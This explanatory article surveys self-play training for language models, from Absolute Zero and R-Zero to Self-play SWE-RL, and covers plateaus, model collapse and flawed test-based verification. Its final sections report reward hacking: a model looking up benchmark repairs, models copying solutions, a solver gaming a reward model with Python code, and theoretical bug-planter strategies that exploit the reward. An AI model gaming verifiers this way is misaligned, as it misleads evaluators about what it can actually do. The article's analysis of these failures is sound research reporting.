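Even if most of the proofs are correct, they do little to settle the dispute over new ability. Given enough attempts, the base model might also have produced a proof that no person had found. Only OpenAI could test this. The share of problems the model can solve is also unclear, because the published results are a selection. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also release the problems the model failed to solve.

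DeepSeek has published its reward rules, its training formula and many of its settings, and DeepMind has described AlphaProof's method in *Nature*. OpenAI has released summaries of its model's reasoning and estimates of the computing it used, but not the model's name or the prompts, so it is unclear how much of the model's success comes from training with verifiable rewards, how much from the human mathematics it learned beforehand, and how much from the hours it spends on a problem. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* they suspect the model posed some of the questions itself, because they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of questions so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's question about this.

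## Language models that set and mark their own exercises

AlphaZero did not need a collection of problems, because every game against itself produced new positions to learn from. The mathematical systems relied on existing problems, with DeepSeek training its model on questions with known answers and AlphaProof starting from about a million problems that people had written. Several research groups have tried to remove this reliance by letting a language model write its own exercises, solve them and mark the results.

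Such a loop has three roles. The *proposer* sets a task, the *solver* attempts it several times, and the *verifier* decides which attempts succeeded. Reinforcement learning then makes the successful answers more likely, and can also reward the proposer for tasks of a suitable difficulty. One model can play all three roles, but the verifier is often a separate program or a second model. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, still count such a setup as self-improvement, as long as it runs without continuous human supervision.

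### Python as the verifier

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses exercises about short Python programs. Each exercise consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. The solver sees part of this and has to work out the rest. For example, a program that doubles a number and adds 3 turns 5 into 13. Given the program, the solver may have to predict the output for 5 (*deduction*) or find an input that produces 13 (*abduction*). In the third type of exercise, *induction*, the solver sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the program. Python then tests this program on inputs the solver has not seen.

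To create an exercise, the model looks at some earlier ones and writes a new program and input. Python runs the program to get the correct output. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages, or give different outputs when run twice. The loop started from one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

The proposer's reward for a task is 1 − r, where r is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. A task solved in 2 of 10 attempts gives a reward of 0.8, one solved in 9 of 10 gives 0.1, and one solved every time gives 0. A task the solver never solves also gives 0, rather than 1, because it may be impossible.

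The table shows average scores on coding and mathematics benchmarks before and after this training. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights. The Chinese company Alibaba makes the Qwen models, and Meta makes the Llama models.

| Base model | Coding before | Coding after | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 | 55.2 | 27.5 | 38.4 |
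| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |

The models improved most in mathematics, although they had practised only on programs. The 7B coder model's average score across mathematics and programming was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Some of the models trained on human-written problems did better than the 7B coder model in mathematics alone, with scores of up to 45.8.

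The gains look less remarkable next to Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, which averages 46.7 over the two subjects. Absolute Zero brought the same base model to 46.8. Self-play therefore replaced a lot of human-made training data, but the resulting model performed only about as well as the one trained in the ordinary way.

Zhao and colleagues also trained only the solver, leaving the proposer's choice of tasks unrewarded. The 7B model's average then rose from 39.8 to 45.4, compared with 46.8 when both roles were trained. Most of the gain came from practising on checked exercises, and only 1.4 points came from learning to set better ones.

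### The majority answer as the verifier

Python can check only exercises that can be written as programs. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one language model and trains one to write mathematics questions and the other to answer them. Instead of checking answers with Python, it treats the solver's most common answer as correct.

The solver answers each question 10 times. If a share p of its answers agree with the most common one, the proposer receives

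1 − 2 |p − ½|

minus a penalty if the question resembles others in the same batch. The reward is highest, at 1, when 5 of the 10 answers agree, and falls to 0.2 when 9 do. After this training, the proposer writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those on which between 3 and 7 of the solver's answers agree, and trains the solver to give the majority's answer. Then the cycle starts again with the improved solver.

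Voting works because it can be more accurate than a single answer. Suppose a question has only two plausible answers, and the solver gives the right one with probability p. The majority of 15 independent answers is right if at least 8 of them are, which has the probability

Σ C(15, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁵⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 8 to 15

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of 15. With p at 60 percent, the majority is right about 79 percent of the time. With p at 40 percent, it is right only about 21 percent of the time. If the solver learns to be as accurate in one attempt as the vote was, a second vote raises the 79 percent to more than 99 and lowers the 21 percent to less than 1.

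On a set of questions divided equally between these two kinds, average accuracy is 50 percent both before the first vote and after the second. The model has become almost certain of all its answers without getting more of them right. Voting helps overall only if the most common answer is right more often than it is wrong. The right answer can win without an absolute majority. If 40 percent of the answers to a question are right and the wrong ones are all different, the right one wins easily.

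R-Zero improved all four models that Huang and colleagues report in detail. It raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.6 to 49.9 (49.1 in another of the paper's tables) and that of the 8B version from 48.6 to 53.7. Two models derived from Llama gained between 2 and 3 points. Qwen3-4B-Base's score on general reasoning tests also rose, from 26.3 to 31.2, but it reached only 26.7 without the filter that discards questions with too much or too little agreement.

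Huang and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero on the same 4B model, which then scored 46.4 in mathematics. In this test, R-Zero's vote among the model's own answers did at least as well as Absolute Zero's error-free verifier, although R-Zero had the advantage of practising on mathematics. On general reasoning, Absolute Zero raised the score of one of the Llama-based models from 7.5 to 16.0, while R-Zero raised it to 11.1.

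### Another model as the verifier

Neither method can mark an answer to a request for advice, and a vote doesn't work when every answer is worded differently. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, instead used a *reward model*, a second language model trained to score answers. Their base model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, acted as both the proposer, which wrote requests, and the solver, which answered them. Training rewarded the solver for high scores and the proposer for requests that led to low ones, so the game was zero-sum, like chess.

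The requests did get harder. After 500 training steps, a typical one was to explain how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000 steps, one was to give instructions for building a submarine that can dive to 100 metres with only the air in a 12-litre scuba tank. Impossible requests keep scores low, but a model can learn little from them.

In some experiments the game ended in nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests with Python code, which scored well even when the code clearly didn't help. Kuba and colleagues therefore added a second score, in which the original model rated each exchange on seven criteria, such as whether the request was clear and the answer useful. Both players received this score, so both gained from sensible exchanges. The researchers say training could then continue practically without limit.

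OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with the base model's, and the trained model won 40.6 percent of the comparisons. Because ties count separately, the base model wins only about a third of comparisons with itself. A model trained on requests from Alpaca, an existing data set, won 40.9 percent, so self-play did almost as well. Self-play still depended on outside data, however, because the reward model had learned its standards from such data. Using one model to judge another also causes problems in work without checkable answers.

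### Early peaks and later decline

All three methods bring gains at first, but most such loops soon stop improving, and many then get worse. Huang and colleagues saw R-Zero decline at every model size they tried. A model with 0.6 billion weights peaked after the first iteration, and one with 4 billion improved for three. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds. Accuracy peaked in the fourth round and began to decline clearly in the ninth.

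Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, found a similar pattern with another method that trains a model on labels it made itself. By the third iteration, the average mathematics score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 for a model with 1.5 billion weights, and from 45.3 to 50.6 for one with 7 billion. Further iterations brought small gains or losses. Yu and colleagues suspect that errors in the labels had built up.

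In R-Zero such errors can reinforce themselves. If the majority is wrong, training makes the wrong answer more common, and the next vote on a similar question is even more one-sided. The proposer gets the highest reward for questions that divide the solver's answers, and the majority is least reliable on those questions. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, note that some other loops avoid this problem because researchers regularly supply correct answers to recalibrate the verifier. They warn that without those answers, a system can slide into "self-delusion".

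Loops that rely on Python can also fail, even though Python's results do not drift. According to Liu and colleagues, Absolute Zero's proposer tends to produce trivial programs like f(x) = x. The reward formula should discourage this, because exercises that the solver always solves earn no reward. But the system saves every valid exercise, regardless of its reward, and shows saved exercises to the proposer as examples, which may help simple ones spread. When Liu and colleagues trained a model with the same kind of exercises, the solver eventually got worse and the proposer's exercises became less varied.

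### Judging answers better than producing them

A loop can teach a model something only if the verifier selects answers that are better than the solver's average. When a model judges its own answers, its advantage as a judge is called the *generation-verification gap*. *Mind the Gap* (Song and colleagues, 2024) measures this gap by how much the quality of a model's answers rises when the model filters them using its own scores.

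Suppose a model gets 30 percent of its answers right and, when judging them, accepts 90 percent of the right ones and 20 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 27 right ones and 14 wrong ones, so about 66 percent of the accepted answers are right. Training on these could raise the model's accuracy from 30 towards 66 percent. However, the remaining wrong answers are ones it has already judged to be right. If it makes the same mistakes again, it accepts everything, so the gap in accuracy between the accepted answers and all its answers is zero, and the model stays at 66 percent. Wang and colleagues list the closing of this gap among the published explanations for why loops decline.

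For some tasks, models may be no better at judging answers than at producing them. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites research in which models without outside feedback failed to correct their own reasoning and often did worse after revising it.

In AlphaGo Zero, search kept choosing better moves than the network alone, because improving the network also improved the search. A majority vote among a language model's answers can't keep its advantage in this way. Once the model gives the same answer every time, a vote among 15 answers gives the same result as a single answer.

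Audrey Huang and colleagues, in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024), call this kind of self-improvement *sharpening*. A model often rates good answers highly even when it is unlikely to produce them at the first attempt. Training makes the highly rated answers more likely, so that the model gives immediately what it previously found only by writing many answers and comparing them. This is useful because one answer takes much less computing than 15. But the improvement is limited. If the model's most common answer is right for 70 percent of a fixed set of questions, perfect sharpening by majority vote gives an accuracy of exactly 70 percent.

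This view fits Yue and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning makes models more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally. It also helps explain how R-Zero could improve without being given any correct answers.

### Model collapse

Training on a model's own output can also reduce variety by accident. A very simple model might learn how often each word occurs in a text of 1,000 words, then write a new text of the same length by drawing words at random with those frequencies. A word that occurs once in the original has about a 37 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of being absent from the new text. If it is absent, a second model that learns only from the new text will never write it, and neither will any later model. Over many generations, more and more rare words disappear.

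Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed that language models can degrade in a similar way, a problem that became commonly known as *model collapse*. Rare content disappears first, and later generations also lose accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study by Dohmatob and colleagues in which even a tiny share of model-made data stopped a model from benefiting from more training data.

Collapse can be avoided, however. In the example, the rare word cannot disappear if every model also learns from the original text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that adding model output to the real data largely prevents collapse, but replacing the real data with it does not. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2024) reported that filtering the output also helps.

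The rules of the game and the search protected AlphaZero from collapse, even though it trained only on its own games. Python gives Absolute Zero similar protection against wrong answers, but not against monotonous tasks. R-Zero's filter offers less protection because it measures only whether the model's answers agree with one another. R-Zero also penalizes similar questions, which helps maintain variety. Without this penalty, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 45.8 in mathematics instead of 49.1.

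### Whether a model can learn from itself

A more fundamental objection is that a model cannot gain information from itself. Information theory has a precise version of this. Let F stand for facts about the world, M for a model, and M′ for the same model after training on its own output. If nothing else enters the process, then

I(F; M′) ≤ I(F; M)

where I is the *mutual information*, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The new model cannot reveal more about the world than the old one did.

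This is true, but it ignores how much computation is needed. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine the best moves in every position. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out those moves and would learn nothing about chess from AlphaZero. In practice nobody can, so AlphaZero's network is valuable even though the rules already imply all the knowledge of good play it contains. Training used an enormous amount of computation to make this knowledge usable.

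Language models can benefit in the same way because many problems are easier to set than to solve. Multiplying 53 by 61 gives 3,233, but finding the two factors of 3,233 takes longer, and with numbers hundreds of digits long it is practically impossible. A proposer can therefore set problems that it could not solve itself. In Absolute Zero's abduction exercises, Python can easily run a program forwards, but the solver has to work backwards from the output to find an input. Liu and colleagues argue that this gap in difficulty lets a model train itself, provided the gap is small enough for the solver to succeed sometimes.

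The argument does not extend to facts that are neither in the training data nor implied by it. The rules of chess determine which moves are good, but not who won last week's tournament. If a model guesses the winner 15 times and takes the most common answer, the result is still a guess. Someone has to look up the winner, just as someone has to measure the strength of a new alloy or test a new drug for side effects. Self-play can still help when a fact follows from several training texts together, no single text states it, and the model has not yet combined them.

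### How much is left to learn

Liu and colleagues use the same idea to explain plateaus. A loop keeps improving, they argue, only while its data contains more and more structure that the model can still learn. To define this structure, they consider how briefly a model P could describe some data X:

|P| + average of log(1/P(X))

The first term is the length of the model's own description, and the second is the information still needed to specify the data given the model's predictions. Among all models within a given limit on size and computing time, they choose the one with the smallest total. The length of that model's description measures the learnable structure, and the second term measures what still looks random.

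For a million zeros, both terms are tiny. For a million coin tosses, the model is just as short because there is no pattern to describe, so almost all the information is in the second term. Neither dataset would be worth training on. Useful data lies in between, where a longer model improves predictions enough to justify its length. Usefulness also depends on the learner, since a pattern that a strong model can learn may be indistinguishable from noise for a weaker one.

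In small experiments with Absolute Zero's three types of exercise, Liu and colleagues estimated the amount of learnable structure in the data by how much effort a model needs to learn it. Induction exercises contained considerably more than the other two types. During self-play, the amount rose and fell sharply instead of growing steadily. These results fit their explanation but do not prove it, because the measure is new and, as they acknowledge, not all learnable structure helps a model solve tasks.

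Wang and colleagues use a simpler measure. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then test how well it predicts the next round's. If its average error per word fragment is 1.2 on the old data and 1.5 on the new, the *learnable information gain* is 0.3. If the small model fits the old data perfectly, the gain equals

D(new‖old) + H(new) − H(old)

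where D measures how much the new data differs from the old, and H measures how varied each set is. In their 15-round run of R-Zero, the gain fell to about zero in the third round, one round before accuracy peaked and six before it began to decline. Four common warning signs, including the variety of the generated text, showed no such pattern. Wang and colleagues suggest stopping when the gain stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds.

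A low gain may be a good reason to stop, but a high gain doesn't guarantee progress, because random nonsense is also hard to predict and would score highly. Under the formula, the gain can also be zero while the data is still changing, if a loss of variety cancels out the difference.

Stopping in time avoids the decline but does not raise the peak. To raise it, Liu and colleagues propose changing the loop. The proposer and verifier have to keep up with the solver, or its exercises become too easy. The model's capacity should also grow, through more weights or more computing time per answer, so that it can learn more complicated patterns. Extra weights may not always be necessary, since AlphaZero's network stayed the same size throughout training.

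They also propose letting the system look for outside information, choosing new documents according to what the solver currently gets wrong. Existing methods do part of this. SPICE, which Liu and colleagues discuss, bases its exercises on a large collection of documents. R-Few, from *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), gives R-Zero's proposer a few human-written examples and mixes human questions into the solver's training.

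Yu and colleagues tested how outside examples affect the variety of a proposer's tasks, using a score that estimates how many clearly different kinds of task a set contains. Without examples, the language models that produced more varied tasks scored 11 and 12. When the proposer's instructions drew on a whole collection of human-written tasks, the score rose to 29, higher than the collection's own 20. Drawing on only one or a few of those tasks raised the score much less.

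More varied tasks do not necessarily make a better solver, and Liu and colleagues did not train a system with all their proposed changes, so it is unclear whether the changes would prevent a plateau or only delay it. Real software is one obvious source of outside information, because it contains programs the model did not write.

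## Self-play on real software

Programmers usually keep a piece of software in a *repository*, which holds the code, its tests and a record of past changes. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, explain why repositories matter for self-play by imagining a person who can learn only by running small Python programs. This person could master every detail of Python but would never find out what programmers have learned from building large systems. Wei and colleagues, most of them at Meta, therefore let a language model play against itself inside real repositories. They cite AlphaZero as an inspiration, and their method, Self-play SWE-RL, is a direct attempt to do for software what AlphaZero did for chess. (SWE stands for software engineering and RL for reinforcement learning.)

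### How the model plants and repairs a bug

One model plays two roles, a *bug-planter* and a *solver*. It works in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment in which it can run code without affecting anything else. Nobody tells it what the software does or how to run the tests. A round has six steps:

1. The bug-planter explores the repository, finds tests that pass, and writes a script that runs them.
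2. It plants a bug, either by deleting parts of the code or by undoing past changes, such as old bug fixes.
3. It deletes or weakens some of the tests that would expose the bug.
4. Automatic checks confirm that the bug is real.
5. The solver tries several times to repair the code.
6. The code that a failed attempt leaves behind becomes a new bug for the solver.

Suppose the repository contains a calendar program. The bug-planter might delete the code that handles leap years, along with a test that checks which date follows 28 February 2028. The solver then gets the damaged code and the deleted test, but no written description of the bug, and has to make the code pass the test.

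In step 4, the chosen tests must pass on the original code, and enough of them must fail once the bug is in place. Some of the failing tests must pass again after the bug-planter has weakened them. The system also restores each changed file separately. If restoring a file doesn't fix at least one failing test, the change to that file was not part of the bug, and the system rejects the exercise.

To stop the solver from cheating, the system deletes the repository's history, where the solver could look up the original code. It also restores the original test files before marking a repair, so the solver gains nothing by editing them.

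Wei and colleagues added step 6 because deleted code is an unusual kind of bug. Programmers more often write code that almost works, as does a solver when it fails. The method turns failed attempts into new exercises only once, because further rounds would probably produce similar bugs.

### The rewards for planting and repairing

The solver receives +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The bug-planter's reward depends on the *solve rate* s, the share of the solver's attempts, typically eight, that repair the bug:

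- −1 if the bug fails the automatic checks
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8s if s is strictly between 0 and 1

If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, s is 0.25 and the bug-planter receives 1 − 0.45, or 0.55. If 6 succeed, s is 0.75 and it receives 1 − 1.35, or −0.35. The solver's average reward is −0.5 in the first case and +0.5 in the second. The two roles therefore have opposing incentives, although the same network plays both.

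This formula seems to favour bugs that are almost impossible to repair. But such bugs usually defeat all eight attempts, and then the bug-planter loses 0.8. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the bug-planter's average reward for a valid bug is

1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

where (1 − p)⁸ is the chance that all eight attempts fail. The average is highest, at about 0.37, when p is about 26 percent. With p at 5 percent it is −0.28, so the bug-planter does best with bugs that are hard but well within the solver's reach.

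### What the model gained

Wei and colleagues trained Code World Model, a Meta model with 32 billion weights, starting from a version that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. They tested it on two benchmarks made from real repositories. In each task, the model reads an *issue*, a written description of a problem or a request, and changes the code. It succeeds if the changed code passes the task's tests. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks checked by people, although some of the tests still have flaws. The public part of SWE-Bench Pro has 731 harder tasks.

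Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. The first gain is about five times the typical standard error of such comparisons, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The model had never practised on issues written in ordinary language, which suggests that it learned something about repairing software in general, not just how to fix bugs it had introduced itself.

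Wei and colleagues also trained the same model on issues and tests that people had written or selected, using the same repositories and settings. The self-play version stayed ahead on both benchmarks throughout training. This is the strongest evidence in the paper for the argument from chess, because AlphaGo Zero also overtook a version that had learned from human games. However, that version only imitated people, whereas both versions here learned by reinforcement learning, so the experiment compares two sources of exercises.

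Further experiments showed which parts of the method mattered:

- With a simple instruction to introduce bugs, the model mostly made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned less from them. Telling it to delete substantial pieces of code worked better, and combining this with undoing past changes worked best.
- A model that only practised repairs, on bugs collected from earlier self-play, did worse than one that played both roles. A model that only practised planting bugs got worse at solving issues.
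- Rewarding the bug-planter for every valid bug, whatever its difficulty, worked almost as well as the full formula.

The last result fits poorly with the comparison to chess, in which an opponent of matching strength is essential. Wei and colleagues suspect that a solve rate based on a few attempts is too noisy for the bug-planter to learn what makes a bug hard. Similarly, rewarding the proposer in Absolute Zero for setting suitable exercises added little. The advantage over practising repairs alone must then have another source. The supply of bugs may change usefully as the model changes, or planting bugs may be good practice because the model has to find out how a repository works and what its tests cover. The experiments don't separate these two explanations.

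### How much of AlphaZero's recipe carries over

Unlike AlphaZero, Self-play SWE-RL starts with a model already trained on a lot of human text and code, and with repositories full of working software. People wrote this software, most of the tests that the bug-planter selects, and the old bug fixes that it undoes. The method doesn't need people to describe bugs, match them with tests or explain how to run those tests. Wei and colleagues accept its dependence on human work, arguing that self-play without outside material cannot acquire knowledge beyond "the fixed environment rules and the model's existing knowledge". They call some results from such methods impressive but implausible.

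The exercises are also limited because every planted bug has a known repair, which is to put back what a programmer wrote. A solver that repaired all of them might still be unable to design anything better than the existing software. In chess, nobody has to supply the winning moves, and AlphaZero could find moves that no human player would have considered.

A deeper difference is that the bug-planter could do well at its game without teaching the solver anything, whereas a chess program that gets better at winning is getting better at chess. The bug-planter's reward is highest when the solver succeeds about a quarter of the time. In an appendix, Wei and colleagues describe a test that passes at random with a chosen probability. If that probability were 26 percent, the bug-planter would collect its highest possible average reward whatever the solver did. Banning random tests would not be enough,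 because a test could compute its result from the text of the submitted code in a way that looks random but always gives the same result for the same code.

The bug-planter could also keep adjusting a single kind of difficulty forever. If the solver struggles with long multiplication, for example, the bug-planter can add digits each time the solver improves. Wei and colleagues present these strategies as theoretical possibilities, but they recommend that developers base the bugs on many real repositories and keep the bug-planter close to its original instructions. These limits are meant to prevent either side from mastering the game, whereas AlphaZero benefited from exploring its game as fully as possible.

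Trials also take a lot of computing power and time. Wei and colleagues used 512 GPUs, the processors on which most AI models are trained, for a run of only 150 training steps. A single attempt can be more than 100,000 word fragments long, and each run of the tests may take up to 90 seconds. AlphaZero, which also used very large hardware, finished more than a thousand games per second. When Wei and colleagues tried to train for longer, the model began to produce gibberish, and they have not found the cause.

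The gains also leave the models far from superhuman. Each benchmark task comes from a change that programmers have already made, so even a perfect score would not show that a model had surpassed them. Other methods have reached higher scores, though from stronger starting points. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists one system that went from 70.6 to 75.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified by making new tools while it worked, and another that went from 68.4 to 77.8 percent using a memory of past code changes.

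Wei and colleagues present their work as a first step towards superintelligent software agents. They argue that human-written exercises will run out or become too easy, while a model can make endless exercises from existing code and adapt them to its own weaknesses. They want to try larger models, separate models for the two roles, and longer tasks such as moving a whole project to a new version of the software it depends on. They also want to hide some tests from the solver, because it could learn to pass the tests it can see without properly repairing the code, although they saw no sign of this.

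The researchers describe several obstacles to the plan. When they asked the model to write issues in ordinary language, it copied the tests, contradicted itself or kept writing the same thing. They doubt that extended self-play can improve communication with people, because two copies of a model may drift into a private language, much as separately trained Diplomacy programs developed incompatible habits. A project that takes months also involves thousands of connected decisions, which tests cannot fully check, and a single reward at the end gives very little information about which decisions were good.

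### Later methods and what they borrow

Three other groups have since tried to improve on this kind of self-play. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, try to keep the planted bugs realistic. Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Socratic-SWE*, aim new exercises at the mistakes the solver has been making. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, have a stronger model help with exercises the solver cannot manage.

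The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. For Socratic-SWE and SWE-growth, "plain self-play" means the researchers' own re-run of Self-play SWE-RL. For Anchored Self-Play, it means a simpler version of the same game.

| Method | Model | Test | Before training | Plain self-play | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored Self-Play | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Bugs in single Python functions | 25.8 | 29.1 | 36.1 |
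| Socratic-SWE | Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | 42.6 | 47.0 | 50.4 |
| SWE-growth | Qwen3-Coder-30B | SWE-Bench Pro | 27.7 | 29.1 | 31.7 |

The re-runs gained 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 1.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, much less than Wei and colleagues did. The re-runs used different models and a different scale of training, and groups that re-run a rival method have little reason to get the most out of it. Still, the original gains may depend a good deal on Meta's model and hardware.

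Choi and colleagues, at Stanford, found a weakness that tests cannot detect, because a test shows whether a change breaks a program but not whether a person would ever make that change. In their plain version of the game, the bugs got harder and the repairs got better, as intended, but the bugs also became less and less realistic. Performance at fixing bugs from outside the game rose early in training and then fell, especially on bugs that people had made or edited.

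The proposed remedy is a set of 900 reference bugs, some made by people and some by language models. The solver practises on these as well as on planted bugs, and the bug-planter earns a bonus for bugs that resemble the reference set. Used separately, the two measures raised the score from 29.1 percent to 29.5 and 30.9 percent. Together they raised it to 36.1 percent. Most of the gain came on bugs in code written by language models. On bugs that people had planted in correct code, the score rose only from 63.7 to 65.0 percent, or less than two tasks out of 127. The outside help is mainly these examples, which include mistakes by gpt-oss-20b, a stronger model than the one being trained.

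In Socratic-SWE, a language model reads records of the solver's attempts and writes short notes on recurring mistakes and on repairs that worked. These notes guide the next exercises. The reward for each exercise depends on how closely training on it would change the model's weights in the same direction as training on a set of trusted tasks. The reward is 1 if the two changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Removing the notes lowered the final score from 50.4 percent to 46.2 percent.

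A larger model, with 27 billion weights, normally writes the notes, but it is hardly needed: the score was still 49.8 percent when the 9-billion-weight model wrote its own. The system depends more on the trusted tasks, which it uses to determine which direction counts as progress. Xiao and colleagues also adapted R-Zero and Absolute Zero to repositories, but both did worse than Self-play SWE-RL. After three rounds, R-Zero had fallen slightly below its starting point.

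SWE-growth relies most on stronger models. Before building it, Liang and colleagues examined 63 planted bugs that the solver had tried to fix four times each. All four attempts failed on 47 bugs and succeeded on 3. Their training method, like DeepSeek's, compares attempts at the same bug, so the model learned nothing from the roughly 79 percent of bugs where all four attempts had the same result. Of the 47 bugs the solver never fixed, a stronger "teacher" model, which scores 38.5 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, fixed 17 at least once.

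The solver therefore imitates the teacher's successful repairs of bugs that the solver always fails to repair. It then practises by reinforcement learning on bugs that it sometimes repairs but the teacher repairs more often. Before both stages, it imitates successful work by Kimi-K3, another strong model. Without that initial imitation, its final score on SWE-Bench Pro was 30.5 percent instead of 31.7.

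It is uncertain how much self-play adds to such teaching. A model that only imitated a teacher on about 6,800 existing tasks reached 30.8 percent, and the gap between that and SWE-growth's score could easily be chance. But SWE-growth needed only 101 human-written issues to start from, and it did much better on Terminal-Bench, where models carry out tasks by typing commands. Its score there rose from 11.0 to 17.2 percent, while the imitating model's fell to 9.8 percent.

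The best model in the world has no stronger teacher, so the most relevant experiment is one by Liang and colleagues with a teacher slightly weaker than the student. Of the 688 tasks that all the models completed, the teacher solved 192, and the student solved 195 before training and 208 after. The trained student solved 25 tasks that neither the teacher nor the original student had solved, so two models can learn from each other's strengths, at least a little. But some of the 25 are probably luck, because results on individual tasks vary a great deal. In the experiment with the stronger teacher, the trained student solved 65 tasks it had failed before and failed 44 it had solved. Liang and colleagues also didn't test whether the original student would have solved the 25 tasks with more attempts.

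Both repository-based successors also levelled off. Socratic-SWE gained 3.6 points in its first round but only 0.4 in its fifth, ending at 52.0 percent, while the re-run of Self-play SWE-RL ended at 48.0. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the fixed collection of repositories, which offers fewer and fewer new weaknesses to practise on. When Liang and colleagues increased the number of starting issues from 101 to 1,000, the highest score on SWE-Bench Pro rose only from 32.0 to 33.3 percent, and the score on Terminal-Bench fell from 17.5 to 16.1.

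## What passing the tests leaves out

In Self-play SWE-RL and its successors, a test suite determines which repairs earn a reward, much as checkmate determines who wins a chess game. But checkmate is the aim of chess, whereas passing the tests is only a sign that a program does what people want. A function that takes two 64-bit integers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and its test suite may try a dozen of them.

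### False passes and false failures

Testing code can produce two kinds of error that chess does not have. Suppose a programmer tests a function for recognising leap years on 2023, 2024 and 2028. A function that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes, although it is wrong about 2100. This is a *false pass*, in which the tests accept wrong code. If the tests look for a function called "is_leap_year" and a model writes a correct one called "leap_year", the tests reject it, which is a *false failure*.

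Training against flawed tests makes a model more likely to write wrong code that passes. Suppose 30 percent of a model's attempts at an easy task are correct, and another 2 percent are wrong but pass. One in 16 passing attempts is then wrong. On a harder task, the model may be right only 1 percent of the time and still have a 2 percent chance of a false pass, so two thirds of the rewards go to wrong code. Reinforcement learning makes both correct answers and false passes more likely, because they earn the same reward. DeepSeek's method gives rare successes extra weight, so it reinforces a false pass more strongly on a hard task.

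False failures also do harm, because good answers go unrewarded and the model may learn to avoid a sound approach. But the model gets no reward for producing more false failures.

Repeated attempts make a false pass more likely even without training. If each independent attempt has a 1 percent chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

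*Reward hacking* means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the verifier instead of doing the intended task. A common flaw in coding benchmarks is that the model can find the correct repair, for example in the project's later history or on the web. According to Hyrax (2026), the software company Cursor found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the repair in 63 percent of its successes on SWE-Bench Pro. When Cursor blocked access to the history and restricted access to the web, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. If the 63 percent applies to the whole benchmark, looked-up repairs made up about 55 points of the original score. The score fell by only 14 points, so the model could apparently have solved most of those tasks without looking up the repair. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis,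 which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions.

The way evaluators count cheating can change an estimate of a model's ability more than 20-fold. The research organisation METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the time a person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating.

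### Audits of two benchmarks

Wei and colleagues measured the gains from Self-play SWE-RL on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI has since stopped recommending either benchmark.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the problems. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for functionality that the description did not specify. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two others.

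The 59.4 percent figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed, where false failures are most common. The 82 flawed problems make up about 16 percent of all 500. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks were flawed. Because the audit looked at failures, it reveals little about false passes and does not show how many of the models' successes were real.

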